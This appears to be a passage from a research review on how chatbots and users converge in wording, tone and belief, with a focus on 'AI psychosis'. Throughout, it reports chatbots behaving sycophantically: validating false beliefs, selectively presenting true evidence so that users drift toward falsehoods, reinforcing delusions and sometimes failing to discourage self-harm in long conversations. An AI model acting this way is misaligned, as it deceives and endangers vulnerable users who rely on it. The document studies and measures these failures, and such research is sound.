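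Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π, and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1, where the replies are unrelated to the truth and the user is equally likely to become certain of either answer. They also simulated a chatbot that made random claims instead of flattering ones. It misled fewer users at every value of π above zero, so false information alone does not explain the result.

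Banning false statements does not fully solve the problem, because a "factual sycophant" that reports only true evidence can still choose which piece to report. Only 40 percent of the evidence favours the falsehood, but a chatbot with two pieces to choose from has at least one such piece 64 percent of the time. If it is always sycophantic, its true statements push the user away from the truth on average once she is about 71 percent convinced of the falsehood. Spirals were rarer than with a chatbot that could invent evidence, but they still became more frequent as π rose, significantly so from π = 0.1.

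Warning the user helps more. The "informed" user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic (π), so she estimates π along with the answer to her question. If π is high, she notices that the chatbot keeps agreeing with her, discounts what it says and remains undecided. At intermediate values, the chatbot is honest often enough to be worth listening to, and she can still spiral if she is unlucky. She spiralled much less often than the naïve user, but significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot for π between 0.1 and 0.5.

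Combining the remedies did not remove the effect either. It remained significant from π = 0.2 upward. Among informed users, the factual chatbot misled more often than the one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that presenting facts selectively leaves fewer statistical traces of sycophancy.

But the remaining effect on informed users must be small. If someone starts at even odds and has a correct model of her source, probability theory implies that her chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. For the informed user, this limit applies to the average over all the values of π she considers possible. The large effects in the paper all involve the naïve user, who reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. "Even in ideal Bayesians" is true of both users, but the naïve user is in much more danger.

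Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters among a billion users. They also point out that Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. Suspicion may therefore protect real people less than it protects the informed user.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* for a user with many hypotheses to choose from. The user states one, and the chatbot supplies examples that would be typical if it were true. A user who mistakes them for a fair sample of the world becomes more and more confident. But across a population, the share of users who favour each hypothesis stays the same on average, so users become more certain without getting closer to the truth.

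They tested this on 557 people with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had three rounds to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12. A second version offered random even numbers, and a third had no instructions about which examples to choose.

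| Chatbot's examples | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The confirming examples all obeyed the true rule, so this is close to a real-life test of the factual sycophant. It supports both links of the loop, since a user's guess affects the chatbot's examples and those examples affect the user's confidence. But three rounds of a number puzzle can't show whether the loop keeps reinforcing itself, or whether people would respond the same way about something that mattered to them.

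### Tipping points and other people

In the linear loop, a runaway deviation grows without limit, which is unrealistic for a tone or a belief. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a restoring force that becomes much stronger as beliefs become extreme. They describe the user's belief by H, the logarithm of the odds of the delusional view against the objective one. For a user with no initial leaning, and with g for the strength of the feedback, their equation is

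rate of change of H = gH − 2r sinh H

Here r measures how strongly the user's own judgement pulls the belief back to neutral. The strength g is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user's belief and how much the user enjoys flattery. The function sinh H is close to H when H is small and grows exponentially when H is large.

If g is less than 2r, every belief returns to neutral. If g is greater, even the slightest leaning grows until the user reaches one of two stable extremes. With r = 0.5 and g = 2, for example, the user ends up about 90 percent sure of one view or the other. Steady outside evidence against the delusion subtracts a constant from the right-hand side. In this example, a constant below about 0.9 only reduces the user's certainty, to 79 percent at the lowest, while a larger one moves the user to the objective view. That would explain why mild counterarguments can seem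 to have no effect until a stronger one suddenly works.

Nobody has estimated these quantities for real users, so the tipping point is still only a property of the equation. The model also predicts that warnings help more than they do in Chandra and colleagues' model, because an informed user is by definition almost immune to flattery, which makes g almost zero and removes the loop.

All of these conversational models simplify the chatbot's behavior. In Chandra and colleagues' model, π is fixed and the chatbot's earlier replies don't affect its later ones, so only the user's belief builds up over the conversation. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction, which speeds up spirals.

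The same paper includes other people, whom the earlier models leave out. Each person in its network is influenced by a sycophantic chatbot and by friends and acquaintances. A few well-connected "teachers" start out as mistaken as everyone else, then move toward the truth at a steady pace whatever the others think. In the simulations, the network left the delusional state only when it included teachers. By the same logic, a user who stops seeing friends loses one of the influences that could end a spiral.

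### Two accounts from psychiatry

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) give a psychiatric account of the loop, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. The title refers to a rare condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion. The researchers point to users' confirmation bias (giving more weight to information that fits existing beliefs) and tendency to attribute human qualities to the chatbot, and to the chatbot's sycophancy and ability to adopt whatever role the conversation suggests. The user's belief shapes the text the chatbot responds to, and the reply then looks to the user like confirmation from an independent and knowledgeable source.

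A proof-of-concept study simulated 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with one playing a user and the other playing the chatbot. Each ten-turn conversation began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The simulated users started with different levels of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

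A lagged regression then showed influence in both directions. The coefficient was 0.374 from the chatbot's message to the user's next one and 0.450 from the user's message to the chatbot's next one, after controlling for each side's own earlier paranoia, the pairing of personas and the position in the conversation.

Using these coefficients at face value as b and c in the linear loop gives bc = 0.168. If the two self-influences were equal, the loop would run away only when they were above about 0.59. So a conversation can calm down even with significant influence in both directions.

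The simulation also has no human in it. A language model playing a worried user may follow the chatbot's lead because language models tend to continue the text they are given, and some of the chatbot personas had instructions to feed paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking, and regard the result mainly as evidence that the chatbot adapts to paranoia in unhelpful ways.

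Augustin and colleagues propose an "amplification spiral" with three components on the chatbot's side:

- Linguistic alignment is the copying of the user's words and grammar. In one case from the press, a user panicked because he thought that his chatbot "partner" had vanished, and the chatbot's usual long replies gave way to short, urgent sentences like his own.
- Hyperpersonalized generation is the production of new content out of the user's own ideas and history. Another user asked a chatbot to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. It reportedly found references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.
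- Sycophancy is validation without any challenge.

The receipt shows why the second component needs its own name. A merely agreeable chatbot would have told the user he might be right, but this one supplied details he could build on. The receipt also shows a weakness of Chandra and colleagues' model, in which the chatbot can support one of two fixed answers but can't contribute a new idea.

Augustin and colleagues think sycophancy may be the most consequential of the three. They present the convergence of all three as a hypothesis and acknowledge that it does not explain why only a minority of users are affected. They use folie à deux only as a metaphor, because a chatbot has no beliefs and no dominant partner passes on a fully formed delusion. A study that finds that a user's and a chatbot's wording grow more similar has measured only linguistic alignment, which may well be the least harmful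 of the three.

### The view that technology only supplies the content

Delusions involved new technology long before chatbots. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* reviews this history from 1810, when John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In 1919, Victor Tausk wrote about patients who attributed their thoughts and movements to "influencing machines". Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000 show a significant increase in delusions of influence and control after radio and television arrived.

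Psychiatrists use the term pathoplasticity for the way culture shapes what an illness looks like without causing it. On this view, someone who would once have believed they were receiving secret messages from a radio now believes they come from ChatGPT, and the chatbot has no causal role in the illness. The records show that technology affects the content of delusions, but this leaves open whether it also makes them more common or longer lasting.

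Other sceptics allow the chatbot a small role. The neuroscientist Michael Halassa, in *AI Psychosis?*, compares using one to hours of confessional writing, which most people recognize as their own thoughts but which can feel like outside confirmation to someone whose grip on reality is weak. He adds that a chatbot, unlike a diary, answers and builds on what the person wrote. A forum post, *A Simple Model of AI "Psychosis"*, attributes most of the phenomenon to risk factors for mania in the user, without needing to assume that chatbots deliberately push people into such states. Cause and effect may also be reversed. According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a clinical review from 2026, it is equally plausible that already vulnerable people turn to intensive chatbot use, which then worsens their condition.

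The usual reply is that a radio, unlike a chatbot, could not respond to its listener. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, one of Augustin's co-authors, accepts in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that the themes are old, but argues that an interactive system can reinforce a delusion in a way that earlier technologies could not. His argument is a good reason to expect chatbots to have a different effect, but it is not evidence that they do. Augustin and colleagues say that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, and that the chatbot may have triggered, amplified or merely been incorporated into a psychosis that was already developing. They mention a patient who relapsed on returning to a chatbot after stopping antipsychotic medication, but this could be expected whether the chatbot contributed to the psychosis or was merely incorporated into it.

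The answer may also differ from case to case. The psychiatrist John Torous and his co-authors distinguish four roles a chatbot can play in delusions, as described in the Harvard Gazette (2026). It can be the catalyst of new delusions, the amplifier of existing ones, a co-author, or just the object of a delusion. The view that technology only supplies content covers the last role.

### What would tell the accounts apart

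Both accounts predict that the user and chatbot will grow alike and escalate together, because a chatbot that merely copies a deteriorating user will also sound worse over time. In the linear loop, if a = d = 0.5, b = c = 0.6 and both sides start at 1, both scores rise by 10 percent per exchange. From the same starting scores, they rise at the same rate if the user gets worse without any influence from the chatbot (a = 1.1, b = 0) and the chatbot follows (c = 0.6, d = 0.5). The two conversations have identical scores throughout, even though the chatbot drives half of the process in the first and none of it in the second.

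The two users diverge if the chatbot's replies change. After ten exchanges, both are at 2.59. If the chatbot gives only neutral replies from then on (v = 0), the first user falls to 0.32 within three exchanges, while the second continues to rise to 3.45. So if the chatbot has a causal role, changing its replies should change what the user later believes or feels, whereas if it only supplies content, the user should get worse at the same rate regardless.

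Ordinary logs contain no deliberate changes to the chatbot's replies, so researchers can only look for cross-influence from the chatbot to the user. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) found that a two-way model fitted the chat logs of people with delusional thinking much better than a one-way model. The chatbot's influence on the user, b, may also be large for a few vulnerable users and close to zero for everyone else. A study of average users could then find almost no influence even though the loop is real for those few.

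## Tests with scripted dialogues and simulated users

Researchers have much more control over a conversation when no live person takes part. They can send the same messages to sixteen models, change one reply and rerun the rest, or let a delusion develop without endangering anyone. In the linear loop of the previous section, such tests can measure how strongly a chatbot responds to a user (c) and to its own earlier replies (d). Researchers learn much less from them about how strongly the user responds to the chatbot (b). A script can't respond, and if a language model writes the user's messages, as in Dohnány and colleagues' simulation, the measured b describes that model and may not describe people.

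### Models in the place of a human speaker

Researchers can compare a model's convergence with a person's by putting the model in the place of one speaker in an existing conversation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Terra Blevins, Susanne Schmalwieser and Benjamin Roth did this with sixteen models from two open families, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Half were pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text. The others were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, trained further to answer requests as a chatbot does.

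Each model read the first five turns of a conversation between two people, then wrote the sixth turn and every second turn after that. The conversations came from everyday dialogues by learners of English, film scripts and radio interviews. At each point, the researchers could compare both the model's line and the original speaker's line with the same preceding turn. Random lines from the same corpus served as a baseline.

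Models often matched the preceding turn more closely than people had. In 79 percent of the 48 combinations of model and corpus, they repeated significantly more of its words. In the learners' dialogues, 24 percent of the distinct words in people's replies also appeared in the preceding turn, compared with 21 percent for random lines, 31 to 34 percent for pretrained models and 24 to 30 percent for instruction-tuned models. (The paper's formula for token novelty gives the share of repeated words, but its reported scores are evidently the share of new words, so these percentages are 100 minus those scores.)

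Instruction tuning brought word repetition closer to the human level, and in two of the three corpora it also reduced the matching of function words. Names were an exception in the learners' dialogues, where the overlap in proper nouns was 1.5 percent for people and 3.7 to 6.7 percent for instruction-tuned models. Larger models seemed to converge slightly less, but none of the 24 correlations between size and convergence was statistically significant. The results for message length are unreliable because the reported scores for film scripts and radio interviews are identical to five decimal places for all sixteen models, almost certainly because of a copying error.

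Some of the excess matching comes from how often a model uses certain types of words regardless of what its partner says. The largest pretrained Llama model used quantifiers such as "some" less often than people did, whether or not the preceding turn contained one. Only 27 percent of preceding turns contained a quantifier, so a model that leaves quantifiers out will usually match the preceding turn. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model overused conjunctions, so it matched its partner less.

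The set-up also differs from ordinary chatbot use. Blevins and colleagues capped each reply at 40 tokens (words or word fragments), far shorter than a chatbot's usual reply, and asked the models only to continue the conversation. On most measures, the models' first lines resembled the earlier turns of the speaker they had replaced more than the partner's, as people's lines did. The models were therefore partly imitating one person's style while adapting to the other's, whereas a chatbot that writes its side of the conversation from the start has no such person to imitate.

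### Two models in conversation

Kandra and colleagues had copies of GPT-4o talk to each other about what makes a day a good day. They gave the copies 17 language styles and paired every style with every other. They took the grammatical constructions in the second half of each conversation and checked whether the partner had used them in the first half. For a construction of average frequency, the odds of such a match were about 22 percent higher within a conversation than between unrelated ones. In 650 human telephone calls, the odds were about 26 percent higher.

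In 506 further conversations between one pair of styles, the two copies' grammar grew more similar throughout, and fastest at the start. This analysis had no shuffled baseline, so the copies may have influenced each other, or each may have drifted from its assigned style back toward GPT-4o's usual one. Kandra and colleagues excluded 12 of the original 136 conversations and 14 of the later 520 because they ended in repeating patterns. Those may be the closest examples in the data of runaway convergence.

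Two models can also share words without adapting to each other. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested whether copies of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, form conceptual pacts. One player described one of 20 abstract shapes on a board, and the other had to identify it. People's descriptions in such games shrink to labels such as "the dinosaur". The GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95 percent of rounds, but their descriptions stayed long. They used about 129 words per round, compared with about 21 for human pairs.

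The researchers built their baseline from artificial pairs, combining a round from one pair with a round from another in which players described the same shape at a similar point in the game. This removes the partners' shared history but keeps the topic the same. Real human partners shared more labels than the artificial pairs did, and the gap grew over the game. For GPT-5, the overlap was close to its maximum in both real and artificial pairs, with no detectable difference. The copies of GPT-5 used the same words because they described shapes in the same way from the start.

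This is good evidence that not all shared vocabulary comes from a pact, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 cannot form one. A session ended as soon as a player broke the rules by revealing the target's tag, so model pairs averaged only 20 rounds, compared with 78 for human pairs. With 20 shapes on the board, the models had few chances to reuse a label. The result is also compatible with the finding that copies of GPT-4o adapted to each other's grammar, since those copies started with different styles, as a user and a chatbot usually do, and so could become more alike.

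### Limiting how far a chatbot adapts

Developers can adjust how much a chatbot mimics its user. *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (Brandt, 2025) describes each message by eight numbers, including its informality, sentiment, average sentence length and share of function words. Synchrony is the cosine similarity between the chatbot's style and the user's, and stability is the similarity between consecutive chatbot replies. A chatbot that copies every change in the user's style has high synchrony but low stability, and may seem incoherent or sycophantic.

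Brandt replayed conversations between 162 people and a companion chatbot, and simulated the chatbot's style under several rules. With unlimited mimicry, stability was 0.542. A rule that capped the changes in style and averaged them over time raised stability to 0.878, while synchrony fell by only 17 percent. Synchrony fell more in three public collections of dialogue.

A chatbot whose style is very stable from one reply to the next could still drift slowly. Suppose the chatbot moves only a fifth of the way toward the user's style with each reply, so that c = 0.2 and d = 0.8. If the user's style stays the same, the chatbot still ends up copying it completely, because c/(1 − d) = 1. This kind of averaging slows the loop but doesn't weaken it, so a developer who wanted to weaken it would also have to limit how far the chatbot's style can move from its normal one. Because the users' messages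 were recordings, the study can't show whether a steadier chatbot would have affected the users.

### Opinions and sycophancy as the context grows

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions about moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests before and after a conversation. In that conversation, two models from different families argued opposite sides for ten rounds. GPT-5 then changed its answer in 54.7 percent of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4 percent, and Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B in about a quarter. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with relevant facts, the figure rose to 72.7 percent.

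Random variation between answers probably explains little of this, since GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of its answers to political questions after researching political figures and their writings on the web. In the persuasion task, most of the change in stated opinions came in the early rounds. The change in what the models did, such as which tool they chose for a task, kept growing as the conversation got longer.

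A model's answers can shift without any argument. After reading political texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its answers to political questions. The models' stated opinions generally moved toward the politics of the text. Masking the sentences closest in meaning to the questions did not consistently reduce the shift, so the text's overall framing seems to matter more than particular facts.

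These percentages measure change, not convergence. If both debaters switched sides, both would count as having changed, but they would disagree as much as before. Geng and colleagues also repeated their questions immediately, so they did not test how long a shift lasted. A stored memory might carry such a shift into a later conversation.

Tests of sycophancy keep the user's position fixed and measure how long the chatbot takes to give in. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) used five-turn dialogues and recorded the turn at which a model first gave in to the user and how often it changed sides. *SPINE* (2026) extends the dialogues to 25 turns, with a second model that reads each reply and chooses its next tactic from a list of fallacies. In one example, the tested model gave a correct explanation and still held to it fully at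 turn 9, so a five-turn test would have counted it as resistant, but it abandoned the explanation at turn 12 when the simulated user challenged it directly.

Tests also have to distinguish giving in from kindness. *FIGS* (2026) scores "calibrated validation" on a separate scale, so a chatbot can acknowledge an upset user's feelings without losing points for sycophancy. In this report's terms, this separates convergence in tone from convergence in opinion.

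### Simulating a delusion-prone user

The best-known test of delusional spirals is Spiral-Bench, which the AI researcher Sam Paech released in 2025. An open model called Kimi K2 plays a trusting, suggestible "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns, on subjects such as conspiracies, AI consciousness and the user's own grand theories. GPT-5 grades each of the tested chatbot's replies for behaviors such as pushback, escalation, sycophancy and reinforcement of delusions. The Decoder reported that at the benchmark's launch, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored above 86 points, where higher is safer, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

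Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, reran 14 of these scenarios with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Most benchmarks test a model through its API, a connection meant for software, but ordinary users type into the ChatGPT website or app. Research assistants therefore pasted Kimi K2's messages into the website by hand, and the team also ran the same scenarios through the API, making 56 conversations in all. Two research assistants graded every reply for four helpful and four harmful behaviors, rating the strength of each from 1 to 3.

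On the website, GPT-4o's harmful behavior was three times as intense as GPT-5's, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. GPT-4o was nearly twice as harmful through the API as on the website. GPT-5 was less harmful through the API, but the difference was smaller. The two graders' scores for individual behaviors correlated at only 0.41, but the main results did not depend on which grader the researchers used.

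Results also changed between runs of a model with the same name. In Spiral-Bench's August 2025 runs, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior. In October, the ratio was roughly the reverse. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain the difference.

Averages can also hide opposite trends within a conversation. On the website, the two models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and less and less afterward, while GPT-5 did so more and more often until near the end. Only GPT-5's pattern would counteract a user's decline. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) similarly points out that each reply may look harmless even when the whole conversation shows the user deteriorating.

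*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by replaying the conversations of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, rather than by simulating a user. A model read the real transcript up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. A judge model scored that reply. The researchers then discarded it and returned to the original transcript for the next message.

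The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, showed delusion-related behavior in 86.2 percent of these replies, but the researchers had picked the passages because they contained harmful behavior. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3 percent, which is a fairer baseline for comparing other models. The rate was 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4, 64.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.0 percent for a version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning. Larger models were not reliably better. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-building behavior, such as romantic affinity, in 27.0 percent of replies, compared with 13.6 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. All of these models already have successors.

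Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested chatbots with a simulated delusional user and found a broadly similar ranking. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model refrained.

Longer conversations made some behavior worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent once Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the context. A model might continue the pattern of its earlier replies, so they also controlled for how often those replies had shown the same behavior. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusion-related behavior by about 4 percentage points.

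One possible reason is that a model's picture of the user changes. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), models wrote down their assumptions about the user during a modified Spiral-Bench. All of them increasingly assumed that the user wanted emotional support, companionship and a sense of belonging, though they may have been right.

### The theory built into the simulated user

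Spiral-Bench grades only the chatbot's replies, so it can't show whether a user became more deluded. In *AI Psychosis: Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this too. To simulate each user, they gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, five posts by a real Reddit user and told it to reply as that person would. Some of the Reddit users had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, while others had never posted about mental health.

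On a scale from 0 to 1, delusion-related language rose by 0.021 per turn over 34 turns with GPT-5 for simulated users from the first group, and fell by 0.013 per turn for the others. Results with two small open models were similar. The rise with GPT-5 can't have been steady, because a straight line with that slope and the reported average of 0.75 would end above 1. The score partly reflects topic, since it comes from a program that learned to tell posts in the mental health forums from posts elsewhere.

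When the researchers then told the chatbot the user's current score before each reply, the score fell by 0.019 per turn instead of rising. This experiment resembles the test proposed at the end of the previous section. Changing the chatbot's replies changed the user's messages, but the user was a language model, and a person with a fixed delusion might respond differently.

The tests differ in how much freedom they give the user's side:

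| Test | Source of the user's messages | Length | Can the user react to the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Real transcripts | Up to 20 messages in the main test | No |
| *SPINE* | A model that applies pressure | Up to 25 turns | Yes |
| *FIGS* | A model with a plan and a profile | 10 messages | Yes, within the plan |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A model playing a "seeker" | 20 turns | Yes |
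| Shimgekar and colleagues | A model imitating Reddit users | 34 turns | Yes |

The main weakness of simulated users is that they follow their designer's theory of how people change. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models with 12-turn scenarios that script how the delusion progresses. Spiral-Bench has Kimi K2 play the user and leaves the details to it, but tells it to be suggestible. If that user becomes more deluded, it may only be because Kimi K2 followed its instructions.

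The choice of simulated character can change which chatbot looks safe. In *AI induced psychosis*, Hua (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did well with Hua's simulated users, although it did poorly on Spiral-Bench. In *AI Craziness Notes*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes such differences to the characters, saying that Hua simulated people with mental problems that could lead to psychosis, while Spiral-Bench simulates something closer to an internet crackpot. Both kinds of people exist, and a ranking based on one may not hold for the other.

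Simulated users can also behave in ways that no person would. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital. The user apparently kept typing to ChatGPT throughout, and GPT-5 responded as if this were normal.

Some researchers check their simulations. Shimgekar and colleagues found that their simulated users' style correlated at 0.75 to 0.80 with the posts of the person they imitated, and at 0.61 to 0.70 with those of a random person. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a benchmark in which experts rate the simulated conversations. But a simulated user can write like a particular person, and seem plausible to an expert, without its opinions changing as that person's would. To test that, researchers would have to give real people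 the same replies and compare how much the real and simulated users changed, much as the museum study had both visitors and a second model write stories with GPT-4o.

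## Experiments with people on wording and emotional tone

Psychologists studied how people talk to computers long before language models existed, and participants in their experiments readily adopted the computer's words.

### Borrowing a computer's words

Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, describes two experiments in which students questioned a database, typing in one and speaking in the other. A hidden person controlled the answers. If a student asked what college Aida attended, the system might answer, "the school Aida attends is Williams." Although the system had evidently understood "college", students switched to its term at the next opportunity 37 percent of the time when typing and 58 percent when speaking. These figures rose to 94 and 88 percent, respectively, when the system had first asked, "by college, do you mean school?"

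Part of this looks like priming, since students borrowed more often when they mentioned an item again immediately than after asking about several other things. When they typed, the rate fell from 72 to 59 percent, averaged over both kinds of answer. Brennan had reasoned that frequent borrowing after a delay would also point to a strategy, such as avoiding errors by using words that an inflexible system is sure to know.

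*Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes three reasons for borrowing a partner's words. The first is priming, which works the same way whoever the partner is. People may also choose words they think the partner will understand. For example, native English speakers sometimes call a rocking chair "the chair that can go back and forth" after a foreigner struggling with English has called it that. Finally, people may want the partner to like them. The review concludes that people generally align more with computers than with other people, largely to make themselves understood.

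*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reported five experiments on this. Participants took turns naming pictures with a partner they believed was either a person or a computer, but all the partner's words came from a script. Participants repeated the partner's terms more often when they thought it was a computer, and more still when the researchers had presented the computer as less capable.

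Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, treat this as an example of a general rule that speakers try harder to be understood when they think their partner has a poor command of language. By that reasoning, people should borrow fewer words on purpose from a modern chatbot, which writes fluently and understands almost any synonym. The high rates from the 1990s are therefore a poor guide to chatbots, although priming and the wish to be liked could still lead people to borrow words.

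### Meeting on the same word

*Human Alignment* (Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues, 2025) compared human and chatbot partners in a word game. In each round, two players each write down a word, then see both. They win when their words match, and they may not reuse any earlier word. Twenty people in the United Kingdom played with each other and with GPT-4o. The researchers sometimes told players truthfully whether their partner was a person or a chatbot and sometimes told them the opposite, to separate the effect of the partner's behavior from the effect of the label.

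Games took an average of 8.4 rounds with GPT-4o and 6.4 with another person. Players won 72 percent of games with GPT-4o and 78 percent with another person, which was not a significant difference. The researchers used ConceptNet, a database of associations between words and concepts, to score how closely each player's word was related to the partner's previous one. Players chose words less closely related to GPT-4o's previous word than to a human partner's. How closely their words were related to their own previous ones did not differ significantly between the two kinds of partner.

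Cazalets and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o moves toward the player's word more than a person would, and that players respond by staying near their own word and letting GPT-4o come to them. This might make sense because partners who both move toward each other's word can miss. In one game, the player began with "sunshine" and GPT-4o with "cellar". The player then wrote "stairs", which goes with a cellar, while GPT-4o wrote "rays", which goes with sunshine, so they still didn't match.

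On this explanation, users converge less on the model when it converges strongly on them, which is the opposite of a runaway. But the evidence for this is weak. In questionnaires, players did not attribute significantly different strategies to GPT-4o and to people, so there is no sign that they consciously noticed it moving toward them. GPT-4o's words may also have been harder to build on, because the researchers set it to choose words with a lot of randomness. All 228 games came from 20 people, so the statistical tests overstate the certainty if they treat every game as independent.

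The published analysis found no detectable effect of the label, although an earlier workshop abstract, also called *Human Alignment*, reported that players' beliefs about their partner affected the results. The published result fits the idea that people no longer make special allowances for a computer, but 20 players are too few to rule out a modest effect.

### A friendly guide and a curt one

The most direct way to test whether users adopt a chatbot's style is to assign the style at random. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) did this with 312 people in the United States who had to find an embassy on a map of a fictional city. A chatbot called NAVI, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, gave them directions one step at a time. It was warm and encouraging with 155 participants, and brief and curt with the other 157. Both versions described the same route.

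The friendly version wrote longer messages and used more positive words than the curt one. Its users wrote messages about as long as those of people with the curt version, showed no clear tendency to adopt its positive vocabulary, and were no closer in style to the version they had talked to. The researchers measured style with embeddings trained to capture how something is written and ignore its topic. They acknowledge that these embeddings may have missed some convergence.

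The style did affect people in other ways. Users of the friendly version rated their satisfaction with the conversation about 6 points higher on a scale from 19 to 133, and 76 percent of them found the embassy, compared with 62 percent of the others. So a chatbot's manner can influence what people think and do without changing how they write. (A further 158 people, who read the directions without any chatbot, did best of all.)

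A second analysis looks more like evidence of entrainment. Derner and colleagues counted words in 37 categories and correlated each participant's usage with their chatbot's. Fifteen correlations were significant after correction for the number of tests, including 0.39 for numbers and 0.31 for personal pronouns. The correlation for conjunctions was −0.23, which indicates divergence.

These correlations do not show whether the user influenced the chatbot or the reverse, and the task could have produced some of them. NAVI's instructions were to give certain details only on request, such as the fact that the correct castle had four towers. A participant who asked whether it was the castle with two towers or four would therefore have used numbers and caused NAVI to use them too, so the chatbot would have been following the user. Derner and colleagues also warn that shared numbers and route terms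 may come from the task.

Random assignment makes the null result more convincing than the correlations, but the result rules out only fairly large effects. The researchers calculated that they needed 170 to 180 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, and they had slightly fewer. Participants also had little reason to chat while looking for an embassy.

### Learners who copy their partner

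People may copy more when they have something to gain from it. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) had 78 university students of German look for differences between pictures of a haunted house. Each student did the task aloud, once with a classmate and once with gpt-realtime, an OpenAI voice model from August 2025.

The researchers looked for grammatical combinations such as "einen Teppich" ("a carpet", with the article in its direct-object form) and counted how often a student's first use of one followed a recent use by the partner. When only the partner's last 15 combinations counted as recent, students took up an average of 5.2 from the AI and 3.2 from a classmate. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how many different combinations each side had used. For single words, they found no reliable difference after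 controlling for how much each side said.

This is limited evidence against the idea that users don't adapt their language to a chatbot's. The human partners were also learners, so the result may reflect the AI's complete and regular sentences, and a fluent German speaker might have had the same effect. The measure also ties each grammatical form to a particular noun. A student who says "einen Teppich" after the AI did may have been primed, or may just be referring to the same carpet. Scheinberg and colleagues accept that only an experiment that varies the partner's language could settle this.

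### Emotional tone in conversations with GPT-4

Emotional tone can spread more in conversations about people's own lives. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 people talk with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Each person had three conversations in December 2023 and January 2024, on randomly chosen topics that ranged from gratitude to hurt feelings. Another 193 people wrote a one-minute journal entry on every topic. After each conversation or entry, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

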